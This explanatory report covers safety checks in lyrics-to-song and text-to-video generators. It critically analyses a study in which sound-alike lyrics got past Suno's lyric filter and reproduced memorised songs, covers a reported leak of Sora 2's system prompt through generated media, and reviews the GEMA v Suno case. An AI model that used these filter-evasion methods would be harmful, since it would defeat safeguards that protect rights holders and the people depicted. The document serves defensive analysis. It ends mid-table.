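# Security risks of generative systems that turn one medium into another: text-to-video and lyrics-to-song

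## How one medium steers another, and where the safety checks sit

Many generative AI systems now take a request in one medium and produce output in another. A lyrics-to-song model turns written lyrics, usually with a short description of style, into a recording with vocals and accompaniment. A text-to-video model turns a written description into a clip, now often with sound. Researchers call each kind of data (text, image, audio, video) a modality, and an input in one modality that determines an output in another is a cross-modal prompt. Suno, from the American company of the same name, is among the best-known song generators. Well-known video generators include Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance and OpenAI's Sora, though OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

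These systems are hard to make safe because the company that runs one can easily check a user's words before the model generates anything, but the melody, face or voice that might do harm exists only in the output. In *Bob's Confetti*, a study of song and video generators, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) call this a modality gap, because commercial filters compare text with text while the protected material appears as sound and pictures.

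### From lyrics to a song

Suno has not published most of its design. The fullest public account of a comparable system is *YuE* (2025), a paper on an open lyrics-to-song model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research group MAP.

A YuE user supplies lyrics, divided into sections such as verse and chorus, and a few tags for genre, mood and instruments. A tokeniser splits this text into tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed list of 32,000, each with its own number. A second tokeniser converts sound into numbered tokens at 50 frames per second. YuE then generates a song by predicting each audio token from the lyrics and the audio so far.

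A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Munich Regional Court I (2026) explained the process in its judgment on a copyright suit against Suno, and the explanation also applies to YuE. The network's last layer has one unit for every possible token. A higher activation means a likelier token, and a function called softmax converts the activations into probabilities. These steps involve no randomness, so identical inputs give identical probabilities. A selection step then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and the network repeats the calculation for the next. Each token represents roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of sound, according to the court, and records properties such as volume, timbre and the presence of a voice, but deliberately omits fine detail.

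YuE generates two tokens per frame, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment, because a single token for the mixture tended to lose the words under the instruments. The voice token depends on everything before it, and the accompaniment token also depends on the new voice token. One minute of song takes 6,000 of these tokens, which carry the melody and the words. A smaller model then adds seven more tokens per frame to each track for acoustic detail, and a final network raises the reconstructed sound to CD sampling rate.

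Steering a generator with a numerical representation of the prompt is called conditioning. In YuE the lyric tokens sit in the same sequence as the audio tokens, so they influence every choice, but the influence fades with distance. When the researchers put the lyrics only at the start, the model began to lose track of them after about 3,000 audio tokens and failed completely beyond 6,000. Their remedy was to place each section's lyrics directly before that section's audio. They also amplify the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The model scores every candidate token twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the two scores:

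score = score without prompt + s × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

At s = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. YuE uses 1.5 for the first section and 1.2 afterwards, which amplifies the prompt's effect and presumably also any association the model learned between particular words and a particular recording.

Suno combines its transformer with a diffusion model. During training, engineers add noise to recordings and the diffusion network learns to estimate that noise. To generate music, the network typically starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in the signal, subtracts part of it, and repeats these steps until little noise remains. If the network also receives a representation of the prompt, its estimate of what is noise and what is music depends on the words.

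The versions of Suno at issue in the Munich court case let a user enter lyrics or a description, choose a style and a title, upload a sample recording and select the singer's gender. Suno returned two recordings for each request. Users could start playing a recording while the system was still creating the file, which matters for the safety checks discussed below.

### From a sentence to a video

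The technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes an early version of the video generator made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A large language model first rewrites the user's prompt, a step users may not know about. ByteDance had trained the video model on clips with long captions covering actions, camera movement and appearance. People rarely type prompts that thorough, so the language model rewrites them to resemble the captions. After its first round of training, it still sometimes strayed from the user's meaning, so ByteDance trained it further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

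Other developers do much the same. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one language model expands the prompt into a short description of the action, and a second turns that description into a structured caption. Google's rewriter can add camera motions, a transcription and sound effects, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. The rewriter is on by default for Veo 2, and developers who call the model from their own software get the rewritten text back only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. So the text that steers the video can contain details the user neither wrote nor read, and a filter applied only to the user's words does not check those details.

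A text encoder then turns the caption into numbers. The video also needs a compact numerical form, because working on raw pixels would take too much computation. Seedance 1.0 compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width, and describes each resulting block with 48 numbers. The same block of 4 × 16 × 16 pixels, with three colour values each, would take 3,072 numbers uncompressed, 64 times as many. The *Sora System Card* describes how OpenAI's first video model similarly compresses videos and cuts them into patches, the counterpart of text tokens.

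A transformer removes the noise while the video is in this compressed form. Some of its layers work within single frames, where the caption's tokens interact with the picture. Others link frames across time and process only visual tokens. A decoder then turns the result into 480p video, and a second diffusion model raises the resolution to 720p or 1080p. Generating a five-second clip at 1080p took about 41 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip.

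The system takes in an uploaded photograph separately from any text prompt. It places the clean image next to the noisy frames and marks which frames to treat as given. Nobody has to describe the person in the photograph, so a text filter has no description to check.

Video and sound used to be generated separately. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a single model that generates both together from text or an image. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance released in China in February 2026, extends this approach, but ByteDance has not publicly described its architecture. Joint generation improves lip movements and timing. It also makes it possible to generate a person's voice from their face, and Seedance 2.0 produced a recognisable voice from a photograph of the speaker.

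### Where a check can sit

An input filter checks the prompt before the system generates anything. An output filter checks the audio, the frames or a transcript before the user receives them. Each filter can miss things the other catches, and operators often run both. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists checks on prompts, frames, audio transcripts, scene descriptions and comments. Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* mentions checks on prompts, uploaded photos and generated videos.

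| Position | What a check there can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Banned words, names, known lyrics | Melody, faces and voices; anything a rewriter adds |
| Rewritten prompt | The text that steers the generator | Whatever the model associates with that text |
| Uploaded file | Faces, voices and known recordings in the upload | Whether the person consented; what the generator will make of the file |
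| Frames | Nudity, violence, faces, written text | Sound, and brief events between the frames it samples |
| Audio | Melody, voices, known recordings | Everything in the picture |
| Transcript | Spoken or sung words | The tune, the tone, whose voice it resembles |
| Published post | Titles, comments, complaints, patterns across posts | Copies that users download and share elsewhere |

Safety checks most often start with the prompt, since refusing it saves the cost of generation. Suno's site rejects lyrics that match copyrighted ones and asks the user to change them. In the Munich lawsuit brought by GEMA, the German collecting society, Suno said that it also restricts artist names and audio uploads and removes tracks after complaints. GEMA replied that these measures did not exist when it sued. The Business Times' *AI music startup Suno launches new models that pay labels* reported that Suno's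 newest models, the v6 family of September 2026, do not let users invoke real artists' names.

On the output side, ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that v6 includes audio watermarking and fingerprinting. A watermark is a signal hidden in the recording that identifies its origin, which helps to trace a track but does not block it by itself. A fingerprint is a compact acoustic signature that software can compare with a library of known recordings. Roh and colleagues doubt that such matching would reliably catch a newly generated imitation, because the imitation sounds like the original but is not the same recording.

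Transcripts are useful because they turn an audio problem back into a text problem, for which good classifiers exist. But they don't record whose voice is used, so the same words performed in a stranger's voice and in a celebrity's give the same transcript.

Timing also limits output filters. If a user can listen to a song while the system is still creating it, a check on the finished file comes too late for the part already heard. An operator would have to check the stream piece by piece or delay playback.

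A safety check applies to one product, but the public may have access to the same model through several. ByteDance's video editor CapCut blocks uploads that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. But outside companies also sell access to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found it unclear whether the safeguards extend to what those services generate. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) says that anyone who uses a real person's portrait as a reference needs identity verification or prior legal authorisation. No classifier can tell from the image whether a user has met this requirement, because it depends on facts about the uploader and the person shown.

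### Counting the paths

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone can feed it input or draw something out of it. This surface grows quickly as a system handles more media. A silent text-to-video model has one input-output pair. Seedance 2.0 accepts text, images, video and audio, and returns video with sound. If picture and sound count as separate outputs, because they need separate checks, it has 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, since each input can affect both what viewers see and what they hear.

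Users can also mix inputs. Four input types allow 15 combinations of one or more, and hence up to 30 combination-output pairs. The technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the limits for a single request as nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, or 15 files plus the written instruction. Checking each file separately is manageable, but files that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A portrait, a voice sample and a short script may each pass, yet together produce a video of a person saying something they never said. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 raised the limits to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, which increases the total from 15 files to 50 and the number of possible pairs from 105 to 1,225. Another version may follow at the end of the year, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans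 Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

The type of task also matters. Seedance 2.0 can take a subject, movement or style from a reference, edit an existing clip, extend a clip forwards or backwards, or do several of these at once. Extension lets a user feed each output back in as the next input and, over several rounds, build a sequence that no single request would reveal.

Song generators are also accepting more kinds of input. The Suno versions in the Munich case took text and sample recordings. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that the v6 models also accept images and video as the basis for a track. These counts of input paths are crude, since some paths carry far more risk than others, but listing the paths is useful because nobody will test one that has been left out.

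### Four things that can go wrong

The first kind of failure is regurgitation, in which a model's output reproduces training material. It is easily confused with memorisation, in which the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store enough about a training item to reproduce all or part of it. Anyone can observe regurgitation by comparing an output with the original, but outsiders can usually only infer memorisation. An output filter may stop a model from delivering a memorised song without removing the song from the parameters, so a test that produces no familiar material does not show that the model has memorised none.

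The parties in Munich disagreed over the definitions. GEMA's were close to the ones above. Suno argued that memorisation means parts of a network specialise in recognising a training example, without necessarily storing it, and that only an exact copy counts as regurgitation. Outputs that only resemble a training item would then be "memorisation effects" and would not prove that the network had stored it. The wider definition seems more useful for music, because listeners can recognise a tune in a new performance even when no stretch of sound is identical to the old one.

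Copying from an upload is a separate problem because the copied material comes from the prompt. When YuE's developers introduced reference recordings too early in training, the model tended to copy the reference instead of composing.

A system can also expose or imitate a person by reproducing their likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. The output alone does not show whether this is wrong, because the same talking portrait may be a birthday greeting that its subject asked for or an impersonation made without their consent.

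Generated media can also reveal hidden instructions. Operators often give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request that the user does not see. In *Lights, Camera… Leakage* (2025), the security company Mindgard reports recovering such instructions from Sora 2 through its generated media. A filter for violence or nudity can miss this kind of leak because the leaked text may look harmless.

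Prohibited content, such as sexual material involving minors or extremist propaganda, is the most familiar category, and classifiers need the least outside information to detect it. Graphic violence, for example, is usually visible in the frames, whereas a filter for copied songs needs the originals for comparison and a likeness filter needs a record of who agreed to what. A clip can belong to several categories, as a sexual video of a real person does.

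### The ordinary attacker

The severity of these risks depends on who the attacker is. Roh and colleagues assume an attacker who can use only the public text interface and cannot see the model's parameters, training data or internal representations. This attacker can revise a prompt repeatedly with a language model's help and needs no musical training. If a product accepts files, an ordinary attacker can upload them too. Someone who downloads an open model such as YuE is in a stronger position because they can run it without an operator's filters.

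Ordinary attackers rely mainly on repeated attempts, which are cheap for songs. At the time of the Munich case, a free Suno account allowed 10 tracks a day, and $10 a month bought 500, or two cents each. Video costs more. One outside provider charged $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0, or $4.50 for a 15-second clip. If an attack succeeds in only 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who uses all 500 tracks has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

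## Sound-alike lyrics that made Suno and YuE reproduce known songs

Lyric filters like Suno's compare text, so they cannot tell whether different words would sound alike when sung. Roh and colleagues tested this gap with phonetic prompts, which are lyrics rewritten to sound like a known song while using different words. Their best-known example, which gave the study its title, changes "mom's spaghetti", from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", to "Bob's confetti". The phrases have unrelated meanings but the same number of syllables, the same stresses and similar vowels.

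The researchers wanted to know whether sound-alike lyrics would pass the filter and also make the model reproduce the original music. Passing the filter does little harm on its own, since new words with a new tune are a new song. If the model reproduces the old tune, it has probably memorised it, and a filter that looks for known words won't detect the copying.

### How the experiment worked

Roh and colleagues posted their study in July 2025 and substantially revised it in February 2026. The main experiment in the revised version covers 11 songs in English and Korean, including Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE", Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" and PSY's "GENTLEMAN". It used three variants per song and produced about 30 Suno recordings.

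The researchers use a phonetic similarity score, Φ, to measure how closely the altered lyrics resemble the originals. It averages seven comparisons of how two texts sound, and identical lyrics score 1. The features that their proposed filter extracts indicate what they mean by sound: short runs of phonemes (the basic sounds of speech), the rhymes at the ends of lines, the pattern of consonants and vowels, and the number of syllables. Φ ranged from 0.586 to 0.973 across the songs, so some altered lyrics were much looser imitations than others.

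Six control recordings used random lyrics, to provide a baseline for similarity between unrelated songs. Another eight controls used paraphrases, which keep a song's theme but change its wording, to test whether the theme alone is enough to reproduce the music.

The main measure was AudioJudge, which prompts an audio language model, here a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate the similarity of two recordings. In the revised study, the model scored similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, the singer's voice and style out of 100, and the results below convert these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also used two conventional measures. CLAP similarity compares numerical summaries of two recordings. CoverID is a distance that reflects whether two recordings are versions of the same song, so a lower number means a closer match.

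### What came back

Recordings made from phonetic prompts scored 0.91 on average, compared with 0.42 for paraphrases and 0.14 for random lyrics. Roh and colleagues report large effect sizes, above 2, meaning that the averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

The song-by-song scores for melody, rhythm and harmony are lower, averaging about 0.76, and they vary widely. "GENTLEMAN" scored 0.93 for melody and "HUMBLE" 0.90, but "Let It Be" by the Beatles scored only 0.45 and "Espresso" 0.43. Roh and colleagues do not explain why the headline average is so much higher.

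The headline figure may also include the scores for voice and style, but that would explain only part of the gap. Even if every recording had scored a perfect 1 on both, the average over all five categories would be (3 × 0.76 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5, or about 0.86. The researchers also published a grid comparing originals with altered versions, in which the matching pairs score between 65 and 92 out of 100. If the grid covers the same 11 songs, the highest average these limits allow is 89.5, which is also below 91. The lower figure of about 0.76 therefore seems safer to use.

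Even with the lower figure, phonetic prompts score well above random lyrics, so the basic finding holds. Their lead over paraphrases is less certain. Paraphrases averaged 0.60 for melody, higher than the phonetic versions of "Espresso" and "Let It Be".

These figures are also averages of similarity. An average of 0.76 could come from many fairly close imitations or from a mixture of near copies and new tunes, and the spread between songs suggests the latter. Calculating an attack success rate, the share of attempts that pass the filter and yield a prohibited output, would require deciding how similar a recording must be to count as a copy.

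The roughly 30 recordings are closer to 11 independent cases, because three variants of one song share a melody, a place in the training data and a level of fame. The controls are even smaller, with six and eight recordings.

### How reliable the judge is

The July version lets readers compare the language model's ratings with the conventional measures. The table shows Roh and colleagues' results from that version for five English-language pop songs on Suno and for YuE's version of one of them, all generated from altered lyrics.

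| Recording | Melody | Rhythm | CLAP (higher is closer) | CoverID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "APT.", Suno | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.852 | 0.119 |
| "Espresso", Suno | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.829 | 0.105 |
| "Let It Be", Suno | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.639 | 0.349 |
| "Can't Help Falling in Love", Suno | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.551 | 0.405 |
| "We Will Rock You", Suno | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.518 | 0.423 |
| "Let It Be", YuE | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.749 | 0.745 |

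The language model's melody ratings are almost the same in every row, while the CoverID distances differ by a factor of seven. YuE's "Let It Be" ties with "APT." for the highest melody rating but is by far the worst match by CoverID distance. Roh and colleagues found that CoverID distances matched human listeners' judgments best, followed by CLAP, so the near-uniform melody ratings probably don't reflect real differences in how much of each tune was reproduced.

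The ratings also changed between versions of the study. In the July version, Suno's "Espresso" had a melody score of 0.90 and the second-highest rhythm score in the table. In the February version, its melody score fell to 0.43, and the melody score for "Let It Be" fell from 0.90 to 0.45. Some of the change may come from new recordings, because Suno gives a different result each time. But the researchers had also rewritten the judge's instructions, replacing a short request for two scores with a detailed request for five.

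YuE produced four versions of Rene Liu's Mandarin ballad "后来" ("Later") from the exact lyrics, each with a different style description or none. Their CLAP and CoverID figures are identical in July and February, so these are almost certainly the same four recordings. Yet the rhythm score of one fell from 0.98 to 0.75, and that of another rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The judge's instructions alone may have caused these changes, so a difference of 0.2 between two songs may be due more to the judge than to the music.

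Phonetic prompts raise another problem, because sound-alike lyrics still sound like the original lyrics when set to a different tune. A model comparing two recordings may respond to the familiar syllables, or recognise a famous song from them, such as "Lose Yourself" from "Bob's confetti", and rate the melody as more similar than it is. The researchers also compared recordings with the wrong originals, and the much lower scores show that the judge does not rate all pop music as similar. This check does not rule out the possibility that sound-alike lyrics inflate the melody scores.

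The study's listening test did not include phonetic prompts, so it does not settle this question. Fifteen people fluent in English, Mandarin or Cantonese compared original songs with YuE recordings made from either the exact lyrics or variations and paraphrases of them. They were asked to ignore the words and rate how similar the music was, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("almost identical"). Recordings made from the exact lyrics received a median rating of about 3.7 in Mandarin and 2.9 in English. For the altered lyrics, the medians were between 1.6 and 1.8 in all three languages.

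These listeners gave lower ratings than the language model did. On recordings made from exact lyrics, AudioJudge gave scores between 88 and 96 out of 100, whereas the listeners' English median was 2.9, just under the middle of their scale. The comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings may cover different recordings. The listening test still supports the claim that exact lyrics can make YuE reproduce music, but it does not directly support the claim about sound.

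*YuE* reports that CLAP scores had almost no relation to listeners' ratings of how well songs followed their prompts, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.14, possibly because CLAP's training included little singing. That test compared text with audio, though, while Roh and colleagues compared audio with audio, a task on which CLAP agreed with listeners fairly well.

### Whether sound is the key

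Roh and colleagues argue that rhythm, rhyme and syllables work as hidden retrieval keys, so that a model can find a memorised song by its sound even without shared words. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that some altered lyrics bring back some songs.

Lyrics that sounded more like the original did not reliably reproduce more of its music, which suggests that phonetic similarity is not the main trigger. The correlation between the phonetic score, Φ, and the similarity of the recordings was positive but weak, between 0.24 and 0.40 depending on the musical feature, and not statistically significant. "HUMBLE" had a phonetic score of 0.730 and a melody score of 0.90, while "Let It Be" had a higher phonetic score, 0.861, but half the melody score.

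This does not refute the theory, because with only 11 songs a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The altered lyrics were also all designed to sound similar, so Φ varied little. Roh and colleagues conclude that phonetic similarity is necessary but not always sufficient, and that other factors, such as how much of a song is in the training data, determine how faithful the copy is. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish that phonetic similarity is necessary. Paraphrases with a melody score of 0.60 suggest that something other than close phonetic imitation can reproduce part of a tune.

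The altered lyrics also share many words with the originals. The researchers measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The average was 0.600 in a sample of three phonetic prompts. In one couplet printed in the study, the altered version keeps six of the original's eight distinct words and replaces the other two with two new ones. Together the texts contain ten distinct words, so the index is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

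Roh and colleagues attribute the overlap to function words such as "his" and "are", but most of the six shared words in this couplet are content words. A model that had learned to link those words to a melody could reproduce the song regardless of how the other two sound. The same problem affects a July result for YuE on Teresa Teng's Mandarin song "月亮代表我的心" ("The Moon Represents My Heart"). It scored 0.95 for melody, but the changes the researchers describe are in the final chorus. The controls so far change words, sound and sometimes meaning at once. A better test would compare sound-alike lyrics that share no words with the original against lyrics that keep the same share of words but sound different.

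#### What the embeddings add

Like other language models, YuE represents text as lists of numbers called embeddings. Roh and colleagues measured the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered lyrics, both in YuE and in Sentence-BERT, a model designed to capture the meaning of sentences. The average similarity was 0.90 in YuE and 0.71 in Sentence-BERT. The researchers take this as confirmation that YuE mainly encodes sound and rhythm.

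Shared words offer a simpler explanation. If two texts have most of their words in the same places, their embeddings will be similar whether or not the model represents pronunciation, and a model that is not designed to separate meanings may be less sensitive to the replaced words. The published comparison contains only originals and their altered versions, so it doesn't show how similar YuE's embeddings are for two unrelated songs. If that similarity were 0.85, for example, 0.90 would mean little.

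Some results fit the theory poorly. "APT." by ROSÉ and Bruno Mars has by far the lowest similarity in YuE, 0.508, although Suno's version of it was among the closest matches in July. The embeddings come from YuE, while the main experiment used Suno, and the two models may represent lyrics differently, which is another reason for caution. The researchers count 12 of 13 songs as more similar in YuE than in Sentence-BERT, but their table supports only 11, because "Gangnam Style" scores 0.991 in YuE and 0.998 in Sentence-BERT. The table also lists that song a second time, under a shorter title and with different numbers.

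#### Which songs are vulnerable

In July, Roh and colleagues suggested that phonetic prompts work best when the words carry the rhythm, as in rap and Christmas songs. "Jingle Bell Rock" is their most consistent example. All eight Suno recordings made from altered lyrics scored 0.95 for melody, with or without a style description. "Jingle Bells" scored lower, from 0.70 to 0.85. Two recordings of it made from the same altered lyrics and style description had CLAP similarities of 0.701 and 0.417. Such differences matter because a user can keep the closer match.

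In the earlier version of the study, the researchers said that many K-pop songs were much more resistant because melody matters more than words in them. In the revised version, however, K-pop songs combined high phonetic scores, between 0.78 and 0.97, with consistently high similarity to the originals, and pop songs varied the most. The two versions used different songs, which may explain the reversal, but genre is not yet a good guide to which songs are at risk.

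How often a song appears in the training data may matter more. Famous songs, especially Christmas songs, exist in many copies, covers and live recordings. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on image generators which found that duplicates in the training data make copying more common. Outsiders can't check whether this is true of Suno's models without access to the training data.

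The YuE tests show more simply that lyrics can retrieve music, because YuE has no operator's filter and the researchers could give it exact lyrics. Given the lyrics to Green Day's "Basket Case" and no style description, YuE generated a song that scored 0.95 for melody and 0.90 for rhythm, with a CoverID distance of 0.174. Jay-Z's "Empire State of Mind" still scored 0.85 and 0.80 with a deliberately unsuitable description that asked for airy, uplifting female pop. That description had more effect on "Lose Yourself", whose melody score was 0.40. In the four versions of "后来", the description mostly affected the voice, with singer similarity ranging from 0.40 to 0.85 while the melody score stayed at 0.90 or above.

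### Screening prompts by their sound

Sound-alike lyrics can get past a filter that compares words, so an obvious remedy is to compare sounds. Roh and colleagues outlined an input filter that could do this. It would convert the user's lyrics into phonemes with a pronouncing dictionary, use a fast approximate search to find songs in a protected catalogue with similar phoneme sequences, and then calculate Φ for the most likely matches.

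High phonetic similarity alone should not be enough for a refusal, however, since a new song may share a theme and some phrases with an old one. The researchers therefore expected attacks to be distinguishable by lyrics that sound close to the original but differ from it in meaning. They tested this on three samples each of three kinds of text. The unrelated and moderately similar texts, which the researchers wrote by hand, should pass.

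| Text | Phonetic score Φ | Word overlap | Sentence-BERT similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.315 | 0.065 | 0.543 |
| Moderately similar | 0.646 | 0.348 | 0.801 |
| Phonetic prompt | 0.953 | 0.600 | 0.840 |

The signature did not appear. Suppose a filter blocks text only if Φ is high and word overlap is below 0.3, the limit the researchers used. The average phonetic prompt has a high Φ, but its word overlap is 0.600, so the filter lets it through. Adding the word-overlap test of meaning makes the filter worse, because the phonetic score alone would have caught this prompt.

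Changing the limit does not help, because phonetic prompts are closer to the originals than the moderately similar texts on both measures of meaning. Any limit high enough to include the average phonetic prompt, such as 0.85 on the Sentence-BERT scale, also includes the average text of the other two kinds, so the condition no longer separates the three. Neither measure really tests meaning here. Word overlap counts the words the attacker left unchanged, and Sentence-BERT seems to respond to the sentence structure the attacker kept.

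The remaining option is a threshold on the phonetic score alone, but a threshold low enough to catch every song in the main experiment would also block the average moderately similar text, which should pass. In the table, the averages for phonetic prompts and moderately similar text are 0.307 apart, and a threshold of 0.80 would separate them. However, the three phonetic prompts in this test were unusually close imitations. In the main experiment, scores went down to 0.586, below the average for moderately similar text. A threshold of 0.80 would have missed "HUMBLE", which scored 0.730 and was one of the songs that Suno reproduced best. To catch it, an operator would have to set the threshold no higher than 0.730, which is only 0.084 above the average for moderately similar text.

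Three samples per category are too few to show how many legitimate lyrics lie in that narrow band. False matches would also increase with the size of the catalogue. The test compared each text with one original, but a real filter would compare it with every protected song and act on the highest score. If one unrelated song in 100,000 exceeded the threshold by chance, a catalogue of a million songs would produce about ten false matches for every prompt. The filter could then block so many legitimate requests (over-refusal) that it would be unusable. Parody would be especially affected, because it often keeps the sound of a familiar line while changing its meaning.

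Word overlap is not clearly a better test. A limit of 0.5 would fall between the averages of 0.600 and 0.348, and a filter using it would be a looser version of an ordinary lyric match. But it would refuse the moderately similar couplet printed in the study, which shares six of 11 distinct words with the original, an overlap of 0.55. An attacker could also respond by replacing more words, though the experiment did not establish whether the models would still reproduce the music.

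Pronunciation also creates difficulties. The Carnegie Mellon University dictionary that the researchers suggest covers English, so Korean and Chinese lyrics would need other resources. Singers stretch and swallow syllables in ways that dictionaries don't record. Suno's existing filter already varied by language, blocking exact lyrics better in English than in Chinese at the time of the study.

A phonetic filter could still be useful as a first stage. An operator could set a low threshold, send suspicious prompts for closer review instead of refusing them, and compare the resulting recording with the songs that the lyrics resemble. Roh and colleagues recommend a similar combination, along with training measures such as removing duplicates. They also suggest looking for prompts whose internal representation is unusually close to memorised material, but they have not tested this.

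### Memorisation in other music models

No independent group appears to have repeated the phonetic experiment on Suno. The closest follow-up, by Vohra and colleagues in September 2026, used far more songs but left the lyrics almost unchanged. They gave ACE-Step 1.5, an open lyrics-to-song model, the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, altering only the places where artists mention their own names. They used software that recognises cover versions to rank all 2,000 original recordings by their similarity to each generated song.

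The right original was among the ten closest matches for 2.2% of the songs (about 44), compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. The figure rose to 5.5% when a language model first wrote a style description from the lyrics and chose a tempo and key. Lyrics alone therefore make some outputs more like the original recording, but for the great majority of songs the effect is too weak for the software to detect.

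Roh and colleagues chose iconic songs, which a model is most likely to have memorised. A sample of popular music gives a much lower rate, even with the real lyrics, though the models and measures differ. Vohra and colleagues also don't know which songs ACE-Step's developers used for training. The model can't have memorised songs it wasn't trained on, so the rate among the songs it did learn from could be higher.

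In informal listening, the recordings made with an automatic description were closer to the originals in tune and structure, but often had a different voice or different instruments. Vohra and colleagues suggest that the description may help the model recognise the song. If so, a step meant to improve ordinary requests also makes the model more likely to reproduce memorised songs.

In their main experiment, they trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, after the model had processed the lyrics. The classifier was right 34.4% of the time among 100 artists. One that only counted words reached 8.5%, and guessing would give 1%. The model therefore represents something about an artist's lyrics beyond vocabulary, though the study does not show whether that is sound, phrasing or subject matter.

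Much of this information is lost in the generated song. A similar classifier given only the generated audio identified the right artist 10.9% of the time, still well above chance, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. A ban on artists' names in prompts, like the one in Suno's v6 models, does not prevent this, because the lyrics can point to the artist without naming anyone.

Outside researchers do most of the testing for memorisation. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) found that few developers measure it in the systems they release. YuE's team did, but Roh and colleagues point out that its analysis covered only exact lyrics and the closest 1% of matches. Meta tested MusicGen, an earlier model that generates instrumental music, by giving it excerpts from its training data, and found that some five-second continuations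 matched the originals exactly or partially. Modrzejewski and colleagues argue that developers should publish a measurement of this kind with every release and describe how they made it.

Access to the training data makes the question much easier to answer. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) audited a model that generates stems, the separate instrument and voice tracks of a recording. The researchers recreated the exact conditions under which the model had seen its training tracks, since these are the most likely to bring out memorised material. They then searched the training set for the closest matches to each generated stem and had listeners judge them. Because they were checking a record of whose music had gone into each output, they counted only copies whose rights holders were missing from that record. They found one, a reproduction of a particular recording.

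Searching the training set can also distinguish a copy from a merely conventional tune. Many pop melodies are alike, so a generated song may resemble a known song only because it resembles hundreds. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a paper on a model that writes notes instead of sound, compares each generated melody with its two nearest neighbours in the training data. If the melody is extremely close to one and much further from the next, the model has probably copied the first. The same test on Suno's "Let It Be" would show whether the recording is closer to the Beatles' song than to any other piano ballad, which is more informative than a similarity score of 0.45 or 0.90.

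The choice of measure also affects the result. Modrzejewski and colleagues summarise a study of audio diffusion models by Bralios and colleagues, which found that comparing spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time) detected copies more reliably than comparing embeddings, as CLAP similarity does. The study also found that models memorise more when their training sets are smaller, which could become relevant as companies move from large unlicensed collections to licensed catalogues.

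Developers can also try to prevent copying during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (Modrzejewski et al., 2025) describes a method that steers the output away from memorised content, and reports that it reduces copying in an open text-to-audio model. Unlike a lyric filter, the method does not depend on the wording of the prompt, but nobody seems to have tested it against phonetic prompts.

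Newer models have since replaced both models in the phonetic experiment. When Suno announced v6, it said it would retire its earlier models, including v3.5 and v4, which the Munich court examined. YuE's successor, described in *YuE2* (2026), first writes a readable score with the melody and chords, then turns the score into sound. An operator could compare that melody with known songs before the model produces any audio.

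## What a Munich court inferred from lyric prompts in GEMA v Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society, gave Suno the real lyrics of six well-known songs, a more direct test of memorisation than using sound-alike lyrics. It sued over the recordings Suno generated, and on 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in its favour (case 42 O 763/25). The case is also a test of a deployed system, because the judges had to decide what could be inferred from the recordings about a model whose parameters GEMA could not inspect. They concluded that the model had memorised all six songs. How often it reproduces them is still unknown, mostly because of how GEMA presented its evidence.

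The judgment is in German. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Unofficial English translation of Munich Regional Court's decision in GEMA v. Suno* (2026) is a machine translation that leaves some passages in German and contains mistakes. For example, it gives the key of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" as B-flat major, but the chords the court describes fit B major. This mistake probably arose because B means B flat in German notation. Fine distinctions in the English wording therefore deserve some caution.

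### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's employees and lawyers entered the original lyrics, title and a musical style for each of six songs into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. The styles were broad, such as "Latino Pop" for "Mambo No. 5", though for two synth-pop songs the testers also asked for male voices. The prompts contained nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Both sides agreed that Suno had trained its model on all six songs.

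The testers entered the same prompt repeatedly for each song, between four and 176 times. At two recordings per prompt, the 338 prompts should have produced 676 recordings, of which GEMA gave the court one for each song.

| Song | Identical prompts | What the court recognised | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
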